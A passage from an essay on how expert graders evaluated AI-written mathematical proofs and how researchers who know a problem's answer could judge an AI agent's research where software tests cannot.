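The graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. But an expert who has spent months on a problem knows where the difficulties lie and can check those pages first. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the standard journals use when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were borderline, so the scores were slightly uncertain.

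The same advantage would help outside mathematics. Suppose researchers give an AI agent a question whose answer they have found but not yet published. The agent's code may run perfectly even if its study doesn't answer the question, and no software test would catch that. The researchers probably would, though they might also be too hard on an approach that differs from their own.

Experts can judge a specific objection or a formal statement even when nobody has solved the problem. Epoch's reviewers judged objections to the flagged problems, and a reader of Lean's definitions can judge a formal statement. The senior mathematician with the unreadable manuscript had neither to work from, so although he could refuse to publish the paper, he couldn't say whether its theorem was true.
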